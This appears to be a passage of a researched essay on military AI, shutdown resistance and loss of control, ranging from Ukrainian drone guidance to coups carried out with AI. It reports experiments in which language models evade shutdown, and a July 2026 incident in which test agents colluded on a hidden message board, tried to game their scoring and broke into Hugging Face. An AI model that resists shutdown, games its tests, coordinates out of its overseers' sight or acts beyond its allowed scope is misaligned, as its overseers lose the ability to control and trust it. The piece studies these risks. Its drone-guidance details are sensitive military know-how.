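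Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023), building on Alexander Turner and colleagues' theorems about power-seeking, asked whether a trained system would oppose shutdown in a situation that its training never covered. Many different reward functions (the scores a system learns to maximise) would have produced the same good behaviour in training, and Krakovna and Kramár assume that the system is equally likely to have learned any of them. Each function that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state to which the system can keep returning. This holds if the system values the distant future almost as much as the present. So at least half of the possible functions oppose shutdown in this situation, and the share rises with the number of states to which the system can return.

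Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. People who have learned not to steal don't start stealing when they see an unfamiliar animal, and current AI systems also carry over much of what they learn to new cases. This seems right about training in general, and it makes the theorem weak evidence about any particular weapon. But it also means that a weapon's behaviour depends heavily on what it was trained to do. A unit that practised obeying recalls in simulated battles would probably obey in similar real ones, but nobody could be as confident that it would obey a ceasefire unlike anything in the simulations.

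Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI threatens human existence, and one of his arguments is weaker when the harm is smaller. He points out that an existential catastrophe would set back many goals, so a system with such goals has a reason to allow a shutdown that would prevent one. But a unit that holds a bridge for a month after its own side has made peace destroys nothing that its objective depends on, so it lacks that reason to allow a shutdown.

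### Do language models accept shutdown?

Researchers have tested language models because these can plan, use tools and explain their choices. The best-known study comes from Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous AI behaviour. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 percent for its o3, but only to 72 percent for xAI's Grok 4.

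The models may have been confused about which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. A run counted as compliant only if the model's next action was to let the shutdown happen. Compliance was 7 percent with no instruction about shutdown, 84 percent when the model was told in advance to comply, and 100 percent when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to carry it out. It stayed at 100 percent when the model was also told it would be wiped and replaced. The paper concludes that the behaviour points to accidents caused by unclear instructions and is not good evidence of a survival drive.

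A reader of the post replied that the models had still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, and had merely given explicit instructions more weight. One of the investigators answered that this reasoning concerned only the task at hand, and was different from a general tendency toward self-preservation. The reader thought the worry was precisely such reasoning, repeated across many tasks. The distinction hardly matters to a commander whose recall order has just failed, but it matters to designers, because clearer instructions can fix confusion in the cases they anticipate, but nobody can write an instruction for every case.

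In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a large shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made interference rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true physical rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 60 percent. The robot was unarmed and a person could have picked it up, but the trials show that shutdown resistance can carry over from software to a physical robot.

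Resistance seems to be much rarer in ordinary work. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests in which the models could check the signature on a stop request. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. In 61 percent of the failures in the developer sessions, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. One model verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In most failures on the two sets of programming tasks, the model kept issuing commands without refusing the request.

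These figures may overstate or understate how much models resist being stopped. The tests recorded how a model answered a stop request, not a prolonged struggle to stay on. Some of the failures were also harmless. In 18.5 percent of the failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. The figures may still be too low, because models can behave better when they recognise a test. Outside judges found the programming tasks easier to recognise as tests than the developer sessions.

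*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what makes such behaviour more common by giving ten models seven office-style computing jobs, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In two of the jobs, the shortcut was to tamper with shutdown controls. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Stressing the job's importance had little effect. Blocking the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. The unit told to defend at all costs is in a similar position once people recall it, because it has no permitted way left to achieve its objective.

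### The break-in of July 2026

The same pressure from impossible tasks contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents went far beyond what their testers had asked. No weapons were involved. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into practice programs through one specified flaw in each. According to its August 2026 report, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

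The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored their work so that they could fool it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing, and several crashed or ended their own runs in the process. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive and fits much better with the persistent pursuit of an objective, which many agents shared by then.

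OpenAI also found that training had encouraged this. In earlier exercises, agents had earned rewards after getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended, and these workarounds became more common as training continued. A military that trained combat software in simulation could make the same mistake. If the score depended on holding a position, a unit that happened to miss a simulated order to withdraw would score well, and training would reinforce whatever had made it miss the order.

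The incident is weaker evidence on whether agents obey an order to stop, because OpenAI gave none while the attack was under way. On 27 June, on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the compromised server offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to pass messages and reach the internet. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected the activity behind it.

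OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test. It says the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

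### Which systems could resist?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the learning methods behind today's AI, has long argued that "there is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts" unless people build them in, as Russell quotes him. Animals have these instincts because their ancestors survived, and machines have no comparable ancestry. Some evidence supports LeCun's view. Gemini complied every time it had clear instructions, even when threatened with replacement, and some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own runs.

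Russell replies that his argument about the off switch requires only that a system have an objective, not an instinct. He gives a similar answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding that it was causing people problems. Russell thinks the program might understand this perfectly well, but the problems would not count against its objective. His point about objectives is compatible with LeCun's about instincts. People still dispute whether designers can reliably make obedience outweigh the mission, and the experiments suggest that with current models they usually can, but not every time.

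Most targeting software is too simple for this dispute to apply. A program that steers a drone towards the shape of a tank turns camera images into control movements. It does not predict what would happen after a recall, so it cannot carry out the second step of the argument. If it keeps attacking after a recall, the cause is a malfunction, a design that ignores late orders, or a person who wants the attack.

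Software that assigns targets across a swarm can plan, but usually within a narrow set of choices. It could pursue a badly chosen objective, as in the gunfire example. It could work against a recall only if its choices affected whether the order got through, for example if it also decided where to send the drones that relay radio signals.

Misalignment in the full sense becomes possible when a general-purpose AI system directs the machines. The drones could be as simple as today's, just as the robot dog had no objective of its own and moved as the language model directed. The AI system directing them could also malfunction. But a system that plans ahead could predict a power shortage and send other machines to secure a supply, which a drone that keeps fighting because of a fault would not do.

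## Why might people hand over this control, and who could abuse it?

Armed forces benefit from weapons that can operate without a radio link, a human decision, a fuel delivery or a mechanic, though not from weapons that ignore their orders. People could therefore build much of the dangerous combination of AI-controlled weapons, energy and maintenance for ordinary military reasons, without any AI system having to seize it. Weapons that depend on so few people would also suit a ruler who wanted an army that never refused an order.

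### What armies gain

In Ukraine, the most pressing reason to hand over control is jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, explains in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, partly because of Russian jamming. A steep dive can also make the drone's antenna lose its satellites, so some drones would need onboard guidance even without jamming. An army that installs guidance software gets more hits but cannot call off an attack once the link is lost.

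Combat can also move faster than people can decide. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second may appear on a ship's radar only about 27 kilometres away, which leaves 90 seconds to respond. An officer who needs 15 seconds to approve each shot can deal with six missiles in that time, so a seventh would get through. The navy could let the ship fire without approval, or keep the officer and try to speed up approvals. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure may make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful, so the officer may approve shots without judging them.

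Delegation also saves staff. According to 24tv.ua's *Украинские дроны вышли на новый уровень работы*, Ukraine's defence ministry says developers have automated up to 95 percent of the cycle of intercepting enemy drones, and the operator only has to pick the target. The ministry does not specify what the percentage measures, but if it is the operator's time, one person could handle up to 20 interceptions in the time that one used to take. A country with fewer soldiers than its enemy will have a strong reason to delegate.

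Delivering military supplies is dangerous. Suppose an outpost needs a 20-person fuel convoy every week, and solar panels halve its fuel use. Over a year, the panels would eliminate 26 convoys, or 520 trips by individual soldiers along a road that the enemy can mine. Robots that changed their own worn parts would spare mechanics similar risks.

Several of these reasons apply at once under the sea. Water blocks most radio signals, and a vehicle that waits on the seabed for months cannot come home whenever a seal leaks. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, argues that AI meant for the deep sea or the battlefield may need the ability to preserve itself, and urges great care in designing it. He developed his scenarios in conversation with ChatGPT, so they are evidence of what is conceivable but little evidence of what any navy plans. Still, they show that a navy would have a good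 reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation, which weakens Yann LeCun's reassurance that AI systems will not have one unless people build it in.

Yamakawa also says that people would lose bargaining power once AI systems no longer depended on human labour to survive, and that people might deliberately delay AI self-sufficiency to keep that power. He adds that this delay could entrench a conflict with any system that was meant to keep itself going.

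Each of these decisions looks sensible on its own, and different offices may make them years apart. Different people buy jam-resistant drones and plan fuel deliveries, and neither group is asking for a force that nobody can stop. Somebody would have to look at all the decisions together to notice that the army was moving towards such a force.

### "If we don't, they will"

Even a government that noticed might carry on because it expected its rivals to. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states compete even when they don't want to dominate, because no higher authority guarantees their safety. They also describe AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command as increasingly essential to military strength. Schmidt once suggested that people would turn off a dangerous AI, but the 2025 paper lists loss of control as one of three main threats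 to national security.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at a US national laboratory, think in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that commanders will "inevitably" decide to replace human operators with AI systems. In their view, a commander will find the AI faster, possibly cheaper and free of human limitations, so turning it down may look irresponsible. As AI systems take on more of the work, operations also become too complex for people to follow, which weakens the case for keeping people in the remaining posts.

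Whether that is inevitable depends on what each side thinks it would gain by being the only one to delegate. The values below are invented for one country, and higher numbers are better outcomes.

| The country's choice | Rival keeps humans in control | Rival delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps humans in control | 10 | 0 |
| Delegates, if the advantage outweighs the danger | 12 | 4 |
| Delegates, if the danger outweighs the advantage | 8 | 4 |

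With the payoffs in the middle row, each side does better by delegating whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival doesn't delegate, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival does. Both sides therefore delegate and get 4 each, although they would have had 10 each if neither had delegated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Chin and colleagues use to describe arms races that leave everyone at greater risk.

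With the bottom row, the country does best by copying its rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma, in which states race only if they believe that others will. If the country thinks its rival will keep humans in control with probability *p*, then restraint is worth 10*p* and delegating is worth

$$8p + 4(1-p) = 4p + 4$$

so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. At 70 percent confidence the country holds back, and at 60 percent it delegates.

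Small changes in belief can therefore start a race that neither side wants. Chin and colleagues warn that companies selling military AI may have exaggerated the threats it is meant to counter, and that the "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality. In a trust dilemma, such exaggeration could be enough to create the threat.

However, Katzke and Futerman were writing about a race to build superintelligence, so their conclusion only partly applies to weapons. They assume a technology so powerful that losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. Losing control of a few hundred drones would be bad, but the state would survive, so a general may well prefer to be the only one who has them. This brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also expect outsiders to be able to recognise a superintelligence project. A software update that takes a person out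 of the loop is much harder to see from abroad, which keeps *p* low.

### Pressure in smaller wars

Most writing on AI and war deals with conflict between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) covers other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. One of its hypotheses is that these wars make loss of control more likely or more harmful, because leaders under pressure give AI systems riskier permissions.

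Kempkey and colleagues describe the process in stages. Fighting raises the value of speed and scale, so leaders deploy a system before anyone has checked it properly. They then let it read sensitive intelligence, issue commands and act without approval. If the system is misaligned, the intelligence helps it understand its situation, and being able to issue commands gives it power. Because nobody has to approve its actions, early signs of trouble go unnoticed. Kempkey and colleagues think the case is strongest in fragile states after years of war, when officials are scarce and AI takes over their jobs. If something then went wrong, there might be nobody with the legal authority or physical access to shut the system down.

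They also give several reasons for doubt. War could make leaders more cautious about unpredictable systems, since a failure in battle can be ruinous. Making a system safe may reduce its performance only slightly, in which case leaders would gain nothing by hurrying. Rules that keep a human in the loop could survive the pressure. AI might also strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption. Finally, it is unclear whether smaller wars add much to the pressure that ordinary competition between AI developers will create anyway.

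The paper calls this hypothesis "the most speculative of the three" it examines and doesn't quantify it. The hypothesis also depends on whether the warring parties can obtain AI capable enough to pose the problem.

Ukraine is a partial test, since it has fought a larger enemy for more than four years and badly needs the advantage. Its forces have given software more to do, mostly in the last part of an attack, but people still choose the targets. Pressure does seem to lead people to permit software to do more, but in this case only where a specific problem required it. Ukraine's targeting software is also too simple to have the kind of hidden aims Kempkey and colleagues have in mind.

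### An army that needs nobody

Many people who worry about robot armies are more concerned about their owners than the robots themselves. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argued that AI was more likely to help a small group gain power over everyone else than to turn on humanity on its own. An army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take over the government, and the book argues that nobody can ignore this capability even if the leaders mean well.

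A ruler normally needs the cooperation of many people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that police and soldiers restrain a government in two ways. First, the government cannot antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Second, they can refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Automating the police and the army weakens both restraints.

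A calculation with invented numbers shows where self-supply comes in. Suppose a coup needs 5 leaders, 100 soldiers, and 40 mechanics, drivers and suppliers. Each of them has a 5 percent chance of warning the government beforehand, independently of the others. The chance that all 145 keep quiet is

$$0.95^{145} \approx 0.0006$$

or about 1 in 1,700. If robots replace the soldiers, 45 people remain and the chance rises to about 10 percent. If the robots also supply and repair themselves, the plot involves only the 5 leaders, who keep the secret 77 percent of the time.

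Real plotters do better than this because they choose people they trust and tell most of them nothing until the day of the coup. But mechanics and suppliers can still refuse to cooperate after the coup has begun, and a usurper's machines can be cut off only if someone who supplies them is willing to stop.

A usurper would also need far less self-sufficiency than a rogue AI would. Coups are usually over within days, so a depot with a week or two of spare parts could be enough. The invented fleet described earlier had nine days' worth. After a successful coup, the new ruler would control the treasury and could pay factories to keep producing. If brief independence at the force level is enough, the danger of abuse would arise well before the danger of an AI system that can survive without people.

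Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out the argument in detail in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They expect AI more capable than humans to make a coup possible for a very small group, even in an established democracy, and they describe three routes:

- Heads of government or military commanders replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
- The leaders of an AI project build in a secret loyalty. Military robots could pass every security test and carry out the coup once the army had deployed them.
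- A few officials or executives get exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to gather power until they can take over.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) illustrates the last route with a hypothetical company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the firm's next system. They do not need their own robots at the start.

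Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The last of these would help most against secret loyalties, because robots from one supplier could oppose a coup by robots from another. It would do little against open loyalty, because a president who lawfully commands all the fleets can give them all the same order. To stop a coup of that kind, either the machines must refuse unlawful orders or people must hold enough posts to block those orders by refusing them.

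People who abuse this control could also lose it to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power themselves. The plotter has to trust the AI to do the work, and has few people to help keep it in check.

### Stolen armies

An enemy could take over an existing robot force instead of building its own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions backdoors, insiders and cyberwarfare as ways to capture military AI, and also discusses automated armies and police that stay loyal to one leader. An enemy may be able to capture a thousand identical machines through one shared software flaw, whereas it would have to persuade or bribe a thousand soldiers more or less one by one.

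Signing recall orders digitally also makes the signing keys worth stealing. A thief with the keys could give orders that the machines accept as genuine, and could change the keys to lock the rightful owner out. If the machines depended on that owner for fuel and parts, the thief could fight with them for only a few days, whereas a force that supplied itself would keep working for the thief.

A drone that resists jamming by accepting no messages in flight is safer in one respect, because a hacker cannot send it commands once it has launched. The hacker has to tamper with it earlier, at the factory, at the depot or through a software update. The owner can guard those points more easily than the airwaves, although insiders already have access to them.

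### Would soldiers do better?

Defenders of military autonomy have good replies to many of these concerns. Self-supply would keep convoy drivers and crews out of danger, and an army that could protect them this way would need a good reason not to. This benefit is also fairly certain, whereas the coup is hypothetical. But most of the benefit comes from the first steps. Solar panels at an outpost, for example, save drivers' lives by reducing fuel deliveries, while the army still depends on its mechanics. A government can therefore accept the argument for self-supply without giving AI control of weapons, energy and maintenance together.

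Armies also value obedience. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself and its software makes an error, it could endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expects drones to still need operators in the short and medium term.

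This is a strong reply to the fear that generals will carelessly hand over everything, but they can still misjudge what they are buying. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations from 2025 in which language models given military roles disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Those models are now old and the wars were simulated, but nobody had intended the models to disobey.

The argument from obedience doesn't answer the fear of coups, because a usurper wants a perfectly obedient army. People who fear misalignment want machines that do as their commander says, but those who fear the commander want machines, or people, that sometimes refuse. Designers could ease this conflict by letting a machine refuse an order to fire but never an order to stop. Even then, one traitor with a valid code could ground the whole fleet.

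Human forces have a poor record too. On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that although support for his coalition had risen from 36 percent of the vote in 1970 to 44 percent in March 1973, he could do little to stop the military from defecting. Soldiers also massacre civilians, out of rage or fear or on orders. A machine that felt no rage and reliably refused unlawful orders might behave better than many armies have.

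How a machine army compares with a human one depends on who writes the machines' rules. In a human army, thousands of people can each refuse an order, though they often don't, as in Chile. Machines could refuse more dependably, but whoever controls their software could remove that ability from the whole army in one night. A country with a weak constitution and a mutinous army might gain from replacing soldiers with machines, but one whose soldiers have stayed out of politics for generations has more to lose.

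### Wanting the enemy's officers in charge

Because humans can refuse orders, Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the best form of arms control might be for each nation to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. They think fully autonomous systems that pursued military objectives without compassion would be more dangerous than the other side's officers, even if those officers aren't trustworthy.

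Fujimoto and Benz's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel whose job was to notify the leadership of incoming missiles. In September 1983 the warning system reported five American missiles, one after another. Petrov distrusted the system and, against procedure, reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellites' warnings. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could allow such disobedience, and whether anyone should build one that could not.

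Petrov's decision may have saved a great many Americans, so the United States had an interest in the judgement of a Soviet officer. This is only one case, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. Officers in other crises might have made things worse. But a person who doubts the machine adds a separate chance to catch its mistakes, which benefits the enemy as much as anyone.

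Keeping people in control slows a military down, so a country that demands this only of its rivals is also seeking an advantage, and the rivals would see that at once. The proposal could work only if both sides accepted it and each could check that the other's officers were really making the decisions. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether a supervisor would overrule the machine or simply approve whatever it recommends.

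## How much do weapons in use today decide for themselves?

Software already steers many weapons to their targets and selects the targets for a few of them, but people still make most of the decisions behind an attack. Phrases such as "AI-controlled weapon" hide this because they treat an attack as a single decision. There are at least seven:

1. Going to war, which means using armed force at all.
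2. Choosing the mission, such as cutting off an enemy's fuel.
3. Launching a particular weapon, or switching on one that is already in place.
4. Choosing the area where the weapon may attack, such as a field or a stretch of sky.
5. Selecting the target, for instance this truck and not the one beside it.
6. Striking, by firing or diving at a particular moment.
7. Breaking off an attack that has already begun.

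The definition of an autonomous weapon system covers selecting and striking targets but not breaking off an attack, which is the decision that matters most to anyone worried about machines that nobody can stop.

People decide on war and choose the mission for every weapon in the table below, which shows who usually makes the other five decisions.

| Weapon | Launching | Choosing the area | Selecting the target | Striking | Breaking off |
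|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and missile defences in automatic mode | Crew | Crew | Software | Software | Crew, if there is time |
| Loitering munitions | Crew | Crew | Operator, or software in some models | Operator, or software in some models | Operator, while the link works |
| Drones with terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Pilot until the link fails, then nobody |
| Drones that pick targets in an area | Crew | Crew | Software | Software | Nobody, if the drone has no radio |
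| Swarms (small trials) | Crew | Crew | Mostly people | Software in one reported mission | Crew, while the link works |
| Armed ground robots | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator, while the link works |
| Armed uncrewed vessels | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator, while the link works |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | Crew | Crew | Remote pilot | Remote pilot | Remote pilot, while the link works |

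A weapon can move from one row to another when its owner changes the software, and some weapons have a switch for it.

### Defences that fire without approval

Ship defences have selected their own targets for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, is a radar and a rapid-fire gun on one mount. The radar detects an approaching object, and a computer works out its speed and path and compares them with limits the crew has set. In automatic mode the gun fires at any object within those limits without anyone approving the shot, though the crew can switch the system off.

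Navies accept this partly because there is little time to approve each shot. The area is also small, and very little else approaches a warship as fast as a missile does. Ukraine is now using the same idea against drones. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a repost of a New York Times report, says AI-driven systems have destroyed dozens of Russian drones.

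Defensive systems can kill the wrong people even when a person approves the shot. In March 2003, the computer of a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The decision was formally theirs, but they fired because they accepted the computer's classification. The missile killed both airmen.

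### From camera image to steering command

Terminal guidance is much more common than software that selects targets. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) opens with a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa, who was attacking a Russian drone team hidden in warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Another pilot had already tried twice with ordinary quadcopters, which are vulnerable to jamming. An attack with terminal guidance goes as follows:

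1. The pilot flies by video and places a box over the target on the screen.
2. The software stores the pattern inside the box, such as its edges and contrast. Some versions also use a neural network, trained on thousands of pictures, to label the object as a tank or a truck.
3. In each new video frame, perhaps 30 times a second, the software looks for the closest match near the last position.
4. It measures how far the match lies from the centre of the image and converts that distance into an angle.
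5. It works out how sharply the drone must turn.
6. The flight controller speeds up some motors and slows others to make the turn, and the next frame shows how far off the drone still is.

Converting the distance into an angle takes simple geometry. If the match lies *x* pixels to one side of the centre, the target's angle from the drone's nose is

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{x}{f}\right)$$

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, *f* is about 1,109, so a target 100 pixels to the right of centre is about 5 degrees to the right.

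The simplest way to steer is to keep the nose pointing at the target. This works for a parked truck, but a drone that does it with a moving truck ends up chasing it from behind. A method from guided missiles, proportional navigation, sends the drone to where the truck will be. The drone turns at a rate of

$$\text{turn rate} = N \times \text{rate at which the direction to the target changes}$$

where *N* is usually between 3 and 5. If the direction to the truck swings by 2 degrees a second and *N* is 3, the drone turns by 6 degrees a second until the swinging stops. Sailors use the same principle to avoid accidents, since a ship that gets closer without changing direction is on a collision course.

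After the first step, the drone doesn't need a radio link, and it never checks whether the attack should still go ahead. If the soldiers beside the truck put their hands up, the drone continues its attack because the truck still matches the stored pattern.

How long this lasts depends on how far away the software can lock on. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that this distance had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. In the camera above, a vehicle 7 metres long is about 26 pixels wide at 300 metres but only 8 at 1 kilometre, so locking on at the longer distance requires a sharper camera or a narrower view.

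A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 300 metres in 12 seconds and 1 kilometre in 40. Locking on from farther away therefore protects the attack from jamming for longer, but if the link fails, there is also a longer period when nobody can call the drone back.

Autonomous navigation makes drones much more effective, if the reported figures are right. CSIS puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 percent for those with autonomous navigation. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs an average of about 6.7 ordinary drones per hit, or 1.3 with autonomous navigation. This roughly fits CSIS's report that one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. However, some of the people interviewed sell this software, and a hit could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

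According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By August 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), both sides were using machine vision at scale, but only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target.

### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian Molniyas, small mass-produced drones that look like model aeroplanes, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

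The main account is Andrew Kramer's New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). According to the experts and Ukrainian officials it cites, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, and once it was close, onboard software selected the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

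Most of the evidence comes from wreckage, and some of it supports the claim much better than the rest. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defences picked up no radio signals from the group, which is good evidence that nobody was piloting them. But as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route, so this does not prove that software selected the target.

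Investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The computer is powerful enough to recognise objects, but it could have been used only for navigation. It held pictures of the terrain, which a drone can compare with its camera view to stay on course without satellite signals.

The best evidence is the code in the drone's computer, whose memory was not encrypted. The Ukrainian experts told Kramer that it listed the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only followed a route would not need such a list. However, the public depends on Ukrainian officials for this account of the code, and Ukraine is at war with the drone's owner.

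Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the Times article. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, which had failed to explode. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, summarising a second Times story, cites air defence officials as saying that the fatal drone carried the same system. The evidence that Russia has tested target-selecting drones in Zaporizhzhia is therefore strong. One of them probably killed these three people, but outsiders have less evidence to check that claim against.

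Even if the Ukrainian findings are entirely correct, software did not choose to kill Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii. People chose to attack a petrol station, and software selected an object there as the target. The drone never reached that object, and the three died because it failed to avoid a building. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, and if it had no radio, nobody could have called it back either.

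When software selects the object to strike, the operators no longer know exactly what the drone will hit. According to Kramer, critics argue that the software could mistake civilians for soldiers, while some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. A camera could make a weapon safer if its software looked for reasons not to strike, but the software in Zaporizhzhia reportedly looked for propane tanks.

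In response, the city has changed its defences, which now include plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks and about 390 kilometres of netting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The sheets are meant to confuse image recognition and would be useless against a drone that flies to coordinates.

### How common is it?

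Activists said armed drones that can strike independently had been used in "some select instances" but not widely, according to the Associated Press report on the November 2026 UN talks, carried by CNA as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Agence France-Presse, in Gulf News, also reported that such weapons were not yet in widespread use, though analysts had noted their deployment by Russia in Ukraine and in US attacks on Iran. In August, however, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use, according to AP (2026). Swissinfo noted that a drone with AI on board may still be under human control.

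Reports of weapons acting autonomously go back several years. Fortune (2021) described a UN report on Libya's civil war that found it likely that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter had tracked and targeted fleeing fighters. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a June 2026 report claiming that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The journal treats this claim as unconfirmed, but Tom's Hardware reports as fact that Ukrainian quadcopters killed soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024.

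CSIS found no autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield in the same period. The test may have been secret, but the difference could also come from how CSIS defined autonomy. It used the word only for systems that pursue goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A quadcopter that attacks the first person it recognises in a field would not meet that definition, but it would still be an autonomous weapon system.

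Russia has used the V2U, a loitering munition, in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes it as identifying and selecting its own targets, and reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* cites a count of some 3,000 Russian Veter drones that can detect and attack targets autonomously. That figure may be the largest of its kind, but it doesn't measure how often crews use this capability.

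Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by late August.

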